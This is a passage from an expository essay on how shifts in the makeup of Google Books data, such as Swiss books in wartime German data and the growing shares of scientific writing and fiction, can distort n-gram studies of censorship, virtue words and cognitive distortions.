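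The most useful output for this purpose is the list of words that contribute most to the difference between periods, because they suggest which books entered or left the corpus. Koplenig tried the method on a corpus of American English whose composition is public. The 1810s differed sharply from the 1820s, and the words responsible included "Enter", "Exit" and "SCENE". Plays made up roughly a tenth of the text from the 1810s and a smaller share in the 1820s, so the method had found a real change in the corpus's composition.

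In *Why the quantitative analysis of diachronic corpora...* (2015), Koplenig concludes that the German corpus for the war years was strongly biased towards books published in Switzerland. The two words with the largest contributions in that data were "Zürich" and "Schweiz" (Switzerland), though they can't show exactly how large the Swiss share was.

Spelling also suggests that Swiss books made up a larger share of Google's German books during the war. Swiss writers use "ss" where other German writers use "ß", as in "Strasse" for "Straße" (street). A discussion on the German Language Stack Exchange forum, *muss vs muß and dass vs daß*, shows that spellings without "ß" peak sharply in Google's German books in 1945. One contributor suggests that the countries that were fighting published less while Swiss publishers carried on much as before, so Swiss books became a larger part of a smaller total.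 Another guesses that some writers just after the war had typewriters without a "ß". People might also have written more about Switzerland during the war, since it was neutral and many refugees went there. But a larger share of Swiss books explains both the spelling and the rise of "Zürich", whereas each of the other explanations accounts for only one of them.

A change in where a collection's books come from can make a name rarer without any censorship. Suppose books from Germany mention a German politician 2 times per million words and Swiss books 0.5 times, and the Swiss share of the collection rises from 5% to 50%. The overall rate falls from 1.93 to 1.25 per million, a drop of 35%, even though writers in both countries mention him as often as before. If the Nazis then removed the name from every book in Germany, the rate would fall to 0.25. A researcher who saw only the overall rate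 might attribute the whole fall to censorship, when part of it came from the larger share of Swiss books.

Swiss books can also hide censorship. The Nazis didn't control Swiss publishers, so a name they had banned could still appear in books from Zurich. The fall in the name's overall frequency could then understate how completely it had disappeared from books printed in Germany. Correcting for the Swiss share might therefore weaken the evidence of censorship for one person and strengthen it for another.

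Historians know about the censorship from bans, book burnings and the regime's own records, but Koplenig's work undermines the use of name counts to measure it. In *The Impact of Lacking Metadata*, Koplenig accepts only a partial link between the changes in the data and the war. The near-disappearance of Chagall's name is still what one would expect under censorship, but to say how much of the fall censorship caused, one would need to know how often the name appeared in books printed in Germany before and during the Nazi period.

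The same problem affects a claim about values. The *Guideline* study found that 20 religious words became more common in German books between 1933 and 1945, with a correlation of 0.79 between frequency and year. It took this as a sign that religion regains importance in a crisis. That may be true, but a growing share of Swiss books would produce the same rise if they were more religious than books printed under the Nazis. The study repeated the test with more common forms of the words and again got 0.79, but, as with Greenfield's synonyms, all the forms come from the same books, so the second test doesn't rule out this explanation.

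Wars can distort the English data too. Pechenick and colleagues found that the total number of words drops substantially during the American Civil War and both world wars. Because of paper shortages and government printing, output probably fell more for some kinds of book than for others.

### What librarians contributed

Despite these problems, the data from before 2000 work better than one might expect. Replying to comments on *Biblio bizarre*, Schmidt said Google had shown that one can get "a remarkably usable dataset" largely by including whatever had been published. Schmidt also thought the data might work only up to 2000 because librarians, many of them long dead, had chosen the books.

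Changes in supply give some support to the idea that a collection is much harder to distort when it depends on many independent buyers than when it depends on a few large suppliers. Librarians at more than 40 universities chose books separately over many decades, so one library's odd tastes had little effect on the total. When Harvard's books dropped out in 1922, word frequencies moved by a few percentage points. But when a single reprint company arrived in 2008, it apparently supplied almost half of that year's books.

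But having many buyers only evens out the differences between them. If they all change what they buy in the same direction, the corpus changes too, without a jump as visible as the one in 2008 to show when. University libraries had good reason to buy more scientific texts in the twentieth century, because their universities were doing more and more science.

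## Genre mix and the apparent decline of virtue words

If university libraries bought more science books as the twentieth century went on, words that scientists seldom use, including many words for virtues, should have become rarer in Google's books even if other writers used them as often as ever. Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America*, reported that virtue words did become rarer in American books, and took this to mean that virtue had faded from public conversation. Journalists covered the result widely, and critics have since applied most of the arguments about genre mix to it.

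### Sixty words over a century

Pelin and Selin Kesebir expected virtue words to become rarer because they thought growing individualism would leave less room for talk of morality. They used the Ngram Viewer to look up word frequencies in American books from 1901 to 2000. According to Doll's (2012) report in The Atlantic Wire, they began with ten words for a person's general moral worth, among them "character", "conscience", "decency" and "virtue". Eight of the ten became significantly rarer. Six had already peaked by 1904, and seven reached their lowest point after 1980. "Ethics" became more common.

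They then looked up 50 words for particular virtues, such as "honesty", "patience" and "humility". Of these, 37 (74%) declined significantly and eight became more common. Christianity Today's *The De-moralization of American Culture*, which quotes an essay by the columnist David Brooks, reports declines of 65% for "bravery", 58% for "gratitude" and 55% for "humbleness".

Kesebir and Kesebir concluded that "moral ideals and virtues have largely waned from the public conversation". They told Doll that it would be a stretch to say Americans had become less moral, but that virtue now takes up less of what people think, say and write. Their claim is therefore about salience. It depends on the first three premises but not on premise 4, the step from salience to values.

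The eight words that rose included "compassion", "integrity", "tolerance" and "reliability". Kesebir and Kesebir suggested that "reliability" rose because statisticians use it as a technical term, and "ethics" because of academic philosophy. This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to words that fell. "Temperance", for example, was also the name of the campaign against alcohol, and probably became rarer partly because that campaign ended. The explanation of "reliability" also counts against their main conclusion, because if there were enough books containing statistics to make "reliability" more common, there may have been enough to make "mercy" rarer.

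### Finding scientific text in the counts

Pechenick and colleagues had no list of Google's books, so they looked for signs of scientific writing in the word counts. They compared decades using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of word frequencies differ. Let p_i be the relative frequency of word i in one decade, q_i its relative frequency in another, and m_i the average of the two. The divergence is

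D = H(M) − ½(H(P) + H(Q)), where H(P) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

H(P) is the entropy of the first decade, the average number of bits per word that the most efficient code would need to record its text. H(Q) is the entropy of the second decade, and H(M) is the entropy of an equal mixture of the two. D is therefore the number of extra bits per word needed when using one code for the mixture instead of a separate code for each decade. It is 0 if the two decades have identical word frequencies and 1 if they have no words in common.

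The total can be split into a contribution from each word:

D_i = −m_i log₂ m_i + ½(p_i log₂ p_i + q_i log₂ q_i)

A word whose frequency stays the same contributes nothing, and a word that occurs in only one of the decades contributes its whole average frequency, m_i. Otherwise the contribution depends on how common the word is and how much its frequency changes. If "the" fell from 50,000 to 45,000 per million, it would contribute about eight times as much as a word that doubled from 100 to 200 per million.

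Pechenick and colleagues ranked the words that contributed most to the difference between the 1950s and the 1980s in the second edition of Google's English data. The two parentheses topped the list, and both had become much more common. Of the top 30 entries, 19 were years from 1968 to 1986. The "al" of "et al.", the percentage sign, "data", "model" and "computer" also rose, while "the", "of", "he" and "his" fell. One would expect these changes if sentences with references such as "(Smith et al., 1978)" made up more of the text.

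Capital letters are another sign of scientific writing, because scientific authors write "Figure 3" where a novelist might write "a figure in the doorway". "Figure" became more common than "figure" in the English data during the 1960s.

Scientific writing also appears in the 2009 edition's fiction dataset, where "Figure" became more common than "figure" in the 1970s. "Patients" was the 13th-largest contributor to the change in the dataset between the 1950s and the 1980s, and "drug", "response" and "therapy" were all in the top 60. Pechenick and colleagues concluded that this dataset can't be considered primarily fiction. The 2012 edition's fiction dataset contains far fewer words, apparently because Google filtered it more strictly, and most technical terms are rare and fairly steady in it. The researchers therefore recommend it as the only English dataset that professional writing does not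 heavily affect.

The many separate signs strongly suggest that technical writing made up a growing share of the English data, but they don't show how large that share was. Some of them could also have other causes. For instance, historians may have cited more sources, and business books may have included more statistics. In the lecture slides *How Google Books misrepresents socio-cultural-linguistic evolution*, updated in November 2025, Dodds (2025) still argues that the large amount of scientific literature makes "a mess" of the corpus and that Google Books needs much more metadata.

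### How much could science explain?

Suppose scientific books never used the word "bravery" and grew from 10% to 40% of the corpus. Other books would shrink from 90% to 60% of it, and "bravery" would become a third less frequent even if nobody changed how they wrote. But "bravery" fell by 65%, so its use in the other books would still have dropped by almost half. Scientific books would have had to grow from 10% to nearly 70% of the corpus to account for the whole fall.

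The growing share of scientific books in the corpus can't explain why virtue words changed so differently in frequency. If scientific books used none of these words, their growth would reduce the frequency of each word by the same proportion. But "compassion" rose while "bravery" fell by 65%, so something else must have affected at least one of them.

That decline could still reflect a change in the mix of genres, because the rest of the corpus contains many kinds of book. In *how not to do things with words*, the literary scholar Underwood (2012) suggested that the apparent decline of moral words might be a decline of genres such as conduct books and admiring biographies. He added that this would still reveal something about literary culture, though not necessarily what the decline of a word like "fidelity" first suggests. Growth in science and the disappearance of conduct books could account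 for much of the decline, but nobody can say how much without knowing each genre's share of the corpus.

### Does society forget faster?

The growth of scientific writing also casts doubt on the original Google Books paper's claim that "we are forgetting our past faster with each passing year". Michel and colleagues based this claim on how often books mention particular years. Mentions of "1880" fell to half their peak by 1912, after 32 years, while mentions of "1973" did so by 1983, after only 10.

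Pechenick and colleagues offer a different explanation. Scientists include the year when they cite a paper, and they mostly cite recent papers. In the full English data, mentions of each year tend to reach a higher peak than mentions of earlier years, but in the 2012 fiction data the peaks don't rise. The faster forgetting may therefore reflect how quickly scientists stop citing old papers, which has little to do with how long a society remembers a war or an election.

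A growing share of scientific references in a corpus could make past years seem to be forgotten faster, even if neither the writers of references nor the writers of ordinary prose forgot any faster. Suppose mentions of a year always take 32 years to halve in ordinary prose and 8 years in scientific references. With no references, total mentions would take 32 years to halve. If references made up 70% of mentions at the peak, the total would halve in about 11 years, roughly a third of the time.

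This casts doubt on the original conclusion but doesn't disprove it, because the comparison with fiction looks at the height of the peaks, while the claim about forgetting is about how fast mentions decline afterwards. A direct test would measure whether mentions of later years also take less time to halve in fiction.

### Journals in a collection that excludes them

Pechenick and colleagues repeatedly attribute the scientific vocabulary to journals and say medical journals strongly influenced the first fiction dataset. But Michel and colleagues say they excluded periodicals, and Google says it excluded serials.

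Both could be partly right. Pechenick and colleagues inferred the presence of journals from vocabulary alone, and textbooks, conference proceedings and collections of research papers contain the same parentheses, percentages and references. These books could produce the whole pattern without any journals. But Google has to rely on catalogue records to recognise a serial, and those records can be wrong. The medical vocabulary in the fiction dataset suggests that Google's labels were unreliable, so Google may well have included some bound volumes of journals as books.

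For anyone counting virtue words, scientific text has the same effect on the total whether it comes from journals included by mistake or from real books, but the remedy differs. Google could remove the journals, which would change the trend. Scientific text from real books belongs in the collection, so researchers need to know its share in each decade.

### Do ordinary words decline too?

Mark Liberman approached the problem from the other direction, by asking what happened to words that have nothing to do with virtue. In a 2018 post on Language Log, Liberman was responding to the writer Jonathan Merritt, who had used the Kesebirs' 74% as evidence that religious language was dying in America. (Merritt also wrote that people speak far less of compassion, though "compassion" was one of the words that had risen.)

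If each of the 50 words had risen or fallen independently and at random, about 25 would have declined, and the probability of 37 or more declining would be less than one in a thousand. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. But a change in the mix of books moves many words in the same direction at once, so the useful comparison is with how many ordinary words declined in the same collection.

Liberman picked 10 words at random from the 34,691 distinct words in 16 novels by Charles Dickens and compared their average frequency in the first and second halves of the twentieth century. Eight declined, including "narrow", "edges", "sport" and "idler", while "sewn" and "row" rose. The proportion of virtue words that declined was no higher than the proportion in this random sample.

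However, ten words is a small sample, and with 8 declines out of 10, the true proportion of Dickens's vocabulary that declined could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. Choosing Dickens also makes declines more likely, because some Victorian words were bound to go out of fashion. "Healths", "squibs", "toddling" and "idler" all fell by more than 40%, while the other four that declined, which sound more modern, fell by only 12% to 26%.

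The most prominent virtue words seem to have fallen further than that. If "bravery" lost 65% of its frequency at a steady rate over the century, its average in the second half would be about 39% below its average in the first. By the same calculation, "humbleness" would be down by about 32%. These may be among the steepest declines of the 50 words, but they suggest that some virtue words declined more than everyday words did.

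Liberman's post also reports that another linguist, Geoff Nunberg, found that words for parts of a church, such as "pew", "spire" and "apse", generally declined by amounts similar to the virtue words. One reader objected that a real decline in religion would reduce these words too. But the first six general terms for parts of buildings that occurred to Liberman ("stairway", "foundation", "roof", "eaves", "arch" and "cornice") also declined, which is harder to explain by a real change in American life, since buildings still had roofs.

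A biomedical researcher who commented on the post checked the common nouns "house", "life", "time", "day" and "world". All except "world" declined substantially, "day" by about 40%. "Mercy", "grace" and "faith" fell by 40% to 60%. If the changing collection alone reduced the frequency of every word by 40%, the remaining decline in those three would be between zero and a third. The commenter tentatively concluded that some of these words may really have declined, but that showing this would require checking many more words.

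These checks show that many English words became less frequent in Google's books during the twentieth century, so a virtue word's decline is weak evidence about morality. The checks don't identify the cause, and Liberman mentions scientific writing, misread strings of letters and changes in linguistic fashion without settling how much each contributed.

### "God" in a balanced corpus

Liberman also looked up "God" in the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), whose compilers try to keep the mix of sources as stable as they can so that the texts are comparable over time. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) describes COHA as containing over 475 million words, arranged by decade from the 1810s to the 2000s. COHA is much smaller than Google's data.

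"God" occurs on average 284 times per million words in COHA in the first five decades of the twentieth century. Liberman's post gives 304 for the last five, although its decade figures average 311. Either way, the word became slightly more common. It was most common in the 1960s, at 344 per million, and least common in the 1980s, at 266.

This is good evidence against the claim that religious vocabulary as a whole was disappearing from American writing. It is weaker evidence that Google's mix distorts trends, because Google's American books show something similar for part of the period. According to another commenter, "God" rose there from about 250 per million in 1940 to about 350 in 2000, after a much larger fall from its 1800 level. The trend for "God" also doesn't show whether "bravery" or "gratitude" declined. The next step would be to look up all 50 virtue words in COHA and count how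 many still decline.

### Replaced words

Even if a word really did fall out of use, writers may have kept discussing the same idea in other terms. A reader of Liberman's follow-up post suggested that people now say "ethics" instead of "morality", "values" instead of "virtue", and "a good person" instead of "decency". The Kesebirs' results partly fit this, since "ethics" rose while "virtue" and "decency" fell. In The New Republic, the linguist John McWhorter made a similar point about "humbleness", which declined while "down to earth" became much more popular.

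Underwood thought the word lists made this problem worse. Kesebir and Kesebir drew their words from a thesaurus and from paid online participants, so the lists reflect what people in the early twenty-first century associate with morality. Underwood pointed out that "professional" now carries a good deal of moral approval, but a study of virtue words could easily overlook it. Someone who wants to know what morality meant in 1900 has to learn it from texts of the time.

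Erez Lieberman Aiden, one of the creators of the Google Books data, replied to Underwood that matching words to concepts was indeed "a big issue". Aiden said this was why the non-linguistic parts of the original paper had relied mainly on dates and people's names, whose meanings are more stable than those of words for abstract ideas.

Someone arguing that virtue words have declined can exclude any rising word by calling it a technical term, and a critic can find a modern substitute for almost any falling word. Researchers would need to choose the substitutes before looking at the graphs, then test whether combined use of the old and new terms had declined.

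### When did the decline happen?

Later studies covering more words and more years found a differently shaped trend from Kesebir and Kesebir. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) tracked 304 moral terms in Google's English books from 1900 to 2007, scaling each word's frequency to its own peak so that common words would not dominate the result. General moral words such as "good", "bad", "moral" and "evil" declined steeply until about 1980, then rebounded just as steeply. Words about purity followed a similar pattern. Words about group loyalty rose for most of the century, while words about authority peaked in the late 1960s.

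Wheeler and colleagues answered the objection about scientific texts by arguing that if neutral scientific reports were diluting moral language, all kinds of it should decline, yet some rose. This rules out uniform dilution, but their loyalty words include "group", "family" and "nation", and researchers often write about control groups and family income. A larger share of scientific and social-scientific books could therefore make loyalty words more frequent and "evil" less frequent.

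They link the rebound after 1980 to the revival of social conservatism under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The rebound began well before publishers' files replaced library scans after 2000, which complicates Liberman's point about the 14 moral and religious words that rose after 2000. The switch to publishers' files probably caused much of that rise, but some of the words may already have been recovering.

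Michael Prinzing, a researcher at Wake Forest University, tracked the Kesebirs' 50 virtue words in American books from 1800 to 2022. Their average frequency fell sharply during the nineteenth century, levelled off around 1920 and began to rise in the 1990s. Prinzing found no significant change between 1900 and 1999.

This result and the earlier study's can both be true, although Prinzing presents them as contradictory. Kesebir and Kesebir counted how many words declined, giving each word the same weight. Prinzing estimated the average change in frequency, which depends much more on common words such as "love" and "faith" than on rare ones such as "humbleness". Suppose nine words each fall from 4 to 2 per million while a tenth rises from 100 to 118. Nine of the ten words have declined, but the average frequency of all ten is unchanged. Prinzing also used a newer edition of the data, in which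 the mix of books may differ.

Prinzing concludes that virtue is now more salient than at any time since around the Civil War. But the analysis does not adjust for the mix of books, so this recovery is no more certain than the decline it replaces. The recovery is strongest in exactly the years when the source of the books changed.

The date of the decline matters because different dates fit different explanations. Language Log's *Ngram morality* (2013) pointed out that David Brooks had combined three studies that focus on different periods. The economist Daniel Klein found that words such as "duty" and "ought" had been declining since the early nineteenth century, and blamed the growth of government after about 1880. Kesebir and Kesebir looked at the twentieth century and blamed individualism. Jean Twenge studied individualistic words and pronouns, focusing on the years since 1960. A slow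 change in the mix of books could produce a decline in any of these periods, so all three explanations remain possible.

### Other languages and other collections

The decline would be less likely to come from a peculiarity of American libraries if it also appeared in other languages. The economist Michael Jetter searched 15 million books from 1800 to 2000 for morally universal language, meaning words that express concern for people in general rather than for one's own group. His abstract, reprinted in New Savanna's *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (2025), reports a marked decline in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian, and the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew.

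This makes a purely American explanation unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a change in the genre mix, because scientific and technical publishing grew in many countries, and research libraries everywhere had reason to collect these works. The eight languages would provide much stronger evidence if each corpus came with a record of how many scientific, religious and literary books it contained.

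*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), a study of Japanese books, reports the yearly share of each of ten library categories, from philosophy to natural sciences. The ranking of the categories by size in one year correlates at 0.966, on average, with the ranking in the next. The study concludes from this that changes in genre are unlikely to explain its results.

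Publishing the shares is an advance on Google's data, but the test would miss a slow change in them. If scientific books grew from 20% to 60% of a collection over a century, they would gain only 0.4 percentage points a year. The ranking would stay the same in almost every pair of neighbouring years, and the correlation would remain close to 1. Comparing the first decade's shares with the last decade's would be a better test.

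Another option is to study a single kind of text. ThePrint's *How AI rated the morality of six decades of pop* (2026) describes a study that used AI to rate song lyrics on ten moral dimensions and found that expressions of harm rose while those of care declined. A growing share of chemistry textbooks can't explain these trends, because the study covered only lyrics, but a shift within pop music from ballads to rap might.

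Ramezani and colleagues used COHA to estimate how strongly people in each decade would have associated a concept with moral words, based on the contexts in which the concept appears. They found almost no correlation (0.084) between how often a concept occurs and how morally charged it is. Diseases became more morally charged between the 1850s and the 2000s, while supernatural beings, a category that includes gods, devils and ghosts, became less so. In the same corpus, "God" was slightly more frequent in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first.

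## Testing whether a trend is more than a change in the mix

Unlike the argument over virtue words, a 2021 dispute in *PNAS* about a supposed surge in depressive thinking produced several tests to separate a change in how people wrote from a change in which books Google held. These tests narrow down what happened but don't settle it.

### Counting distorted thoughts

People with depression are prone to what psychologists call "cognitive distortions", which are habits of thinking inaccurately and too negatively about oneself, other people or the future. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021), in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, looked for traces of these habits in books to find out whether whole societies can become more or less depressed.

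A panel of specialists in cognitive behavioural therapy chose 241 short English phrases as markers of 12 kinds of cognitive distortion. *Global Catastrophizing* (2021), a blog post about the paper, explains that "you always" suggests overgeneralising, "everyone knows" suggests mind-reading, and "will never end" suggests catastrophising. Others are ordinary phrases such as "I am a" and "will be". The count ignores the words that follow, so "I am a lady" scores the same as "I am a loser".

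Some evidence from sources other than books supports the list. Earlier research found that the phrases were more common in the language of people with depression than in a random sample. Psychologists still use the list on posts by individuals. For example, *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression* applies it to Bluesky and Reddit.

For the study of books, the team translated the list into Spanish and German and searched the third edition of Google's data, from 1895 to 2019. This gave them about 9 million American books, 3.8 million German ones and 1.7 million Spanish ones. They divided each phrase's yearly count by the number of full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, which is roughly the number of sentences. They then converted each result to a z-score:

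z = (rate in that year − average rate over all years) / standard deviation over all years

In American books the phrases became rarer for most of the twentieth century and reached their lowest point in 1978. Their use then rose, faster after 1999 and faster still after 2007, to almost two standard deviations above earlier levels. A similar rise began in Spanish books in 1984. In German books the phrases peaked after both world wars, then changed little until 2007, when they jumped to nearly two standard deviations above their average. The researchers mention inequality, social media and the recession that began in 2007 as possible causes, but call this speculation.

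Converting to z-scores puts rare and common phrases on the same scale but hides the size of a change. A phrase whose rate usually varies by 2% gets a z-score of 2 when its rate rises by 4%, and so does a phrase whose rate usually varies by 50% when its rate doubles. Readers therefore can't tell from the published curves whether the surge was a few per cent or several hundred.

### The null model

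People choosing phrases today might pick modern ones, which would be more common in recent books whatever anyone's state of mind. To check for this, Bollen and colleagues built a null model, a simulation of how the curve would look if there were nothing special about the chosen phrases. It has four steps:

1. Draw 241 phrases at random from Google's data, with the same mix of lengths as the real list. (For example, 86 of the English phrases have three words.) Accept only phrases that occur in at least 100 of the 125 years.
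2. Divide their counts by the number of sentences and convert the results to z-scores, as for the real phrases.
3. Repeat this until there are 10,000 random sets, each with its own curve.
4. For each year, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves.

In recent decades the real phrases rose well above this range in all three languages. The researchers took this as evidence against recency bias, because Google holds far more recent text than old, so a random draw should favour recent phrases too. One reader, in a forum post also called *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, doubted that the draw had worked as intended, because the random phrases seem to have been more common early in the twentieth century than later.

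The null model has a more serious weakness as a test for changes in the mix. A random set includes phrases from dialogue, legal prose, chemistry and geography. If novels take up a larger share of the corpus, the dialogue becomes more common and the chemistry rarer, so the set's average may hardly move. But the 241 real phrases all come from everyday personal language. If novels use most of them more than other books do, most will rise together, far above the range for random sets, even if the writing within each genre stays the same.

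A null model that controlled for a change in the mix would use random phrases that favour fiction as strongly as the real ones do. The random phrases would also be as common as the real ones, which are more common than about 95% of all phrases in the data. Most phrases in a random draw are rare, and their counts vary proportionally more by chance, so the same percentage rise gives them a smaller z-score. For example, a 16% rise would be half a standard deviation for a rare phrase whose standard deviation is 32%, but two standard deviations for a common phrase whose standard deviation is 8%.

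Bollen and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their own 241 phrases and got nearly the same curve every time, so the surge doesn't depend on a handful of phrases. This test can't rule out a change in the mix either, because every sample of phrases is counted in the same changing set of books.

### The objection about fiction

Three days after the paper appeared, the historian Benjamin Schmidt, who had earlier traced the BiblioBazaar reprints, attacked it on Twitter. According to Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), Schmidt argued that the change came from the books Google had taken in. Publishers' files had replaced library scans around 2000, and the share of fiction had risen sharply. Words such as "toes" and "hair", which are more common in novels than in legal writing, had also become more frequent. "Thou", "thee" and "thy" spiked again around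 2016, as publishers sold more reprints of old books. In a message quoted in New Savanna's post on the paper (2021), Schmidt added that academic articles had accompanied the 2009 and 2012 editions, while the 2020 release seemed to have almost no documentation.

Schmidt then made the criticism in a formal letter with the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (2021). Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues set out the letter's main arguments and answered them one by one in their reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*.

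According to the reply, Schmidt and colleagues showed that the more common a word is in fiction relative to other writing, the more its frequency tends to have risen, as one would expect if the share of fiction had grown. They also showed that the frequency of the 241 phrases follows the frequencies of their individual words. Bollen and colleagues answer that this is inevitable, because nobody can write "completely bad" without writing "completely" and "bad".

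That answer is weaker than it sounds. Nearly all uses of "completely" are outside the phrase "completely bad", so the phrase could become much more common without any visible change in the frequency of either word. Suppose "everyone" becomes 30% more common and "thinks" 20% more common. If writers combine them no more readily than before, "everyone thinks" will rise by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56). Only a larger rise would show a surge in the phrase itself. If the phrases only kept pace with their words, the surge reflects a change in general vocabulary, and a larger share of fiction in the corpus is one obvious possible cause.

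Schmidt and colleagues also noted that "Derrida", the name of a French philosopher, appears more often in books than "The Beatles". Bollen and colleagues call this comparison irrelevant because they follow each phrase over time and don't compare one phrase with another. But they are assuming that the collection's bias stayed the same (premise 1), which is what the two sides disagree about.

### How much fiction can explain

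Bollen and colleagues accept that the phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English overall. They calculate that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, and say the observed rise was much larger.

The 16% is plausible. *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, a related study that shares two authors with the paper on distortions, estimates that fiction grew from about 5% of Google's English data before 1975 to about 35% in recent years. Suppose the phrases occur 100 times in a given amount of English overall and 143 times in the same amount of fiction. If "English overall" was 15% fiction, the rate in other books must be about 92. Increasing fiction's share from 5% to 35% then raises the total from 95 to 110, or by 16%. The rise would be 14% if the figure for "English overall" came from the early period and 25%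 if it came from the recent one.

There is also a limit to how much a change in the mix can raise the rate of these phrases. Even if novels had replaced every other kind of book, the phrases would have ended up only 43% above their rate in English overall, as long as novelists and other writers used them as before. A larger rise would need another cause.

But Bollen and colleagues give no percentage for the observed rise, and it can't be calculated from the z-scores alone. A 16% rise equals two standard deviations if a phrase's standard deviation is 8% of its average. If the typical phrase varied that little, the growth of fiction could explain the whole surge seen in American books.

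The 43% may also understate how much fiction affects the curve. If it comes from adding up all the phrase counts, a few very common phrases dominate it, whereas in the published curve a rare phrase matters as much as a common one. Suppose "will be" occurs 2,000 times per million words in every kind of book, while "everyone thinks" occurs 4 times per million in fiction and once per million elsewhere. When fiction grows from 5% to 35% of the corpus, "will be" stays the same and "everyone thinks" rises 78%, from 1.15 to 2.05 per million. Their combined rate rises by less than 0.1%. Bollen and colleagues don't explain how they averaged the phrases, so neither the 16% nor the 43% ceiling necessarily applies to the curve they published.

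Their best evidence avoids this problem. They subtracted the counts in Google's fiction dataset from the English counts, reran the whole analysis, and got almost the same curve. If the growth of that fiction had caused the surge, most of the surge should have disappeared.

This test depends on fiction being labelled correctly. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* warns that English minus fiction still contains some fiction, because Google relies on libraries and publishers to identify it. Unlabelled novels probably can't explain much of a trend, though. If they grew from nothing to 10% of the remaining books, and used the phrases about 50% more often than the rest, they would raise the phrases' overall frequency by only about 5%.

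Changes within non-fiction are a bigger problem, because subtracting fiction doesn't remove them. Publishers supply memoirs, self-help and advice books that university libraries had less reason to buy, and these books are full of phrases like "I am a" and "you always". They may use some of the phrases even more than novels do, in which case the 43% ceiling doesn't apply to them.

The dates don't clearly favour either side. The American rise began in 1978, about two decades before publishers' files replaced library scans, so the switch can't have started it. But the share of fiction also began to grow after 1975, and for most of the century before that, the phrases had been declining while scientific writing took up more of the corpus. Bollen and colleagues dismissed scientific writing as an explanation because more of it should make the phrases rarer, and they had found an increase. That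 argument doesn't apply to the decrease they found before 1978. Growth in scientific writing followed by growth in fiction would produce a curve with roughly this shape.

The German peaks don't settle the question either. Bollen and colleagues regard the high levels during and after the wars as a sign that the phrases pick up real distress. But the second peak came in 1946, and Koplenig showed that Swiss books were heavily overrepresented in Google's German data in the years just before it.

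Schmidt and colleagues are right that the collection changed in a way that favours these phrases, and the null model doesn't control for it. But Schmidt's first claim, that different books explained everything, goes further than the evidence, because the surge remained after the labelled fiction was removed. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* found something similar for words to do with sentiment and intuition. They surged in both fiction and non-fiction, but the surge was stronger in the combined data because the share of fiction was growing. Something outside labelled fiction changed in Google's books after 1980, possibly how people wrote or which kinds of non-fiction Google received.

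### Five procedures from within the same data

Most researchers who use Google's data can't see which books it contains, so they look for safeguards that need only the word counts. The psychologists Nadja Younes and Ulf-Dietrich Reips recommend five in their *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*: compare several languages, check the English results against fiction, look up the other grammatical forms of each word, add synonyms, and standardise the frequencies. They estimate that only about 3% of earlier psychological studies had used both synonyms and any form of standardisation.

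Some of these procedures protect well against misreading a word. The more common forms of the German word "eigen" ("own" or "personal"), such as "eigenen" and "eigene", all become more frequent over time, but "eigen" itself becomes rarer, which taken alone would suggest a decline in individualism. "Heiligen", a form of the German word for "saint", is 13 times as common as the dictionary form "Heiliger". Anyone who counts only dictionary forms may be tracking unusual usage.

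Testing synonyms also weakens the finding that German religious words became more common between 1933 and 1945. When synonyms replaced the original words, the correlation with year fell from 0.79 to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. It rose to 0.85 when the researchers combined both sets of words and standardised them, so the finding depends heavily on the choice of words and method.

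The standardisation is meant to correct for the changing data. In theory very common words should have a steady frequency, but "the" lost about a fifth of its frequency over the twentieth century, and the Italian "di" ("of") gained about a tenth. Younes and Reips therefore convert the target words and a set of common words to z-scores and subtract one total from the other. For Italian religious words from 1900 to 2000, the choice of method even changes the direction of the trend:

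| How the frequencies were combined | Correlation with year, original words | Correlation with year, common forms and synonyms added |
|---|---|---|
| Added up as they are | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| Added up, then divided by "di" | −0.76 | −0.84 |
| Converted to z-scores, then added up | +0.24 | −0.28 |
| Z-scores minus those of common words | +0.51 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Simple addition lets a few common words dominate, while z-scores give every word the same weight. Both methods are defensible, but they answer different questions, as did the two studies of virtue words that found opposite results. Younes and Reips prefer the method that combines all their safeguards, which finds no significant trend in Italian. The table also shows that a researcher who tries several methods and reports only one could find either a religious decline or a revival.

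A correlation also measures how steadily a word's frequency changes, not how much. A word that lost 2% of its frequency in a straight line would have a correlation of −1. As with z-scores, a reader can't compare the result with the likely effect of a change in the mix.

Subtracting or dividing by the rate of common words does little to correct for a change in the mix. In the earlier example, scientific books grow from 20% to 60% of a corpus, and a virtue word falls from 82 to 46 per million with no change in usage within each genre. If "the" occurs 60,000 times per million in general books and 55,000 in scientific ones, its overall rate falls from 59,000 to 57,000. Dividing by "the" then turns the virtue word's 44% fall into a 42% fall. The correction is small because every kind of book uses "the" at a similar rate. Control words work better when their rates, like those of the words under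 study, differ widely between genres.

Comparing languages can't rule out a change that affected all of them, such as Google's switch to publishers' files. The surge in distorted phrases appeared in three languages, and Google supplied the books for all three. The fiction dataset removes the effect of scientific writing if its books are labelled correctly. The religious words declined in fiction too (−0.96). Twenge and colleagues found that "I" and "me" also rose in fiction, though a fashion for first-person novels could explain that rise.

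Younes and Reips concede that they don't address how varied the books are. They describe Google's one-million-book sample as better balanced but advise against using it because Google has never updated it. They also report that it gives similar results. But that random sample keeps each year's mix of subjects, so the agreement between the two datasets is no evidence that the mix was harmless.

In Younes and Reips's Russian example, religious words became rarer in books around the 1920s, stayed rare, and recovered in the 1990s. This fits the Soviet campaign against religion very well, but Younes and Reips, citing Koplenig, accept that some change in the data might have caused part of the pattern.

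### Adjusting each word for its topic

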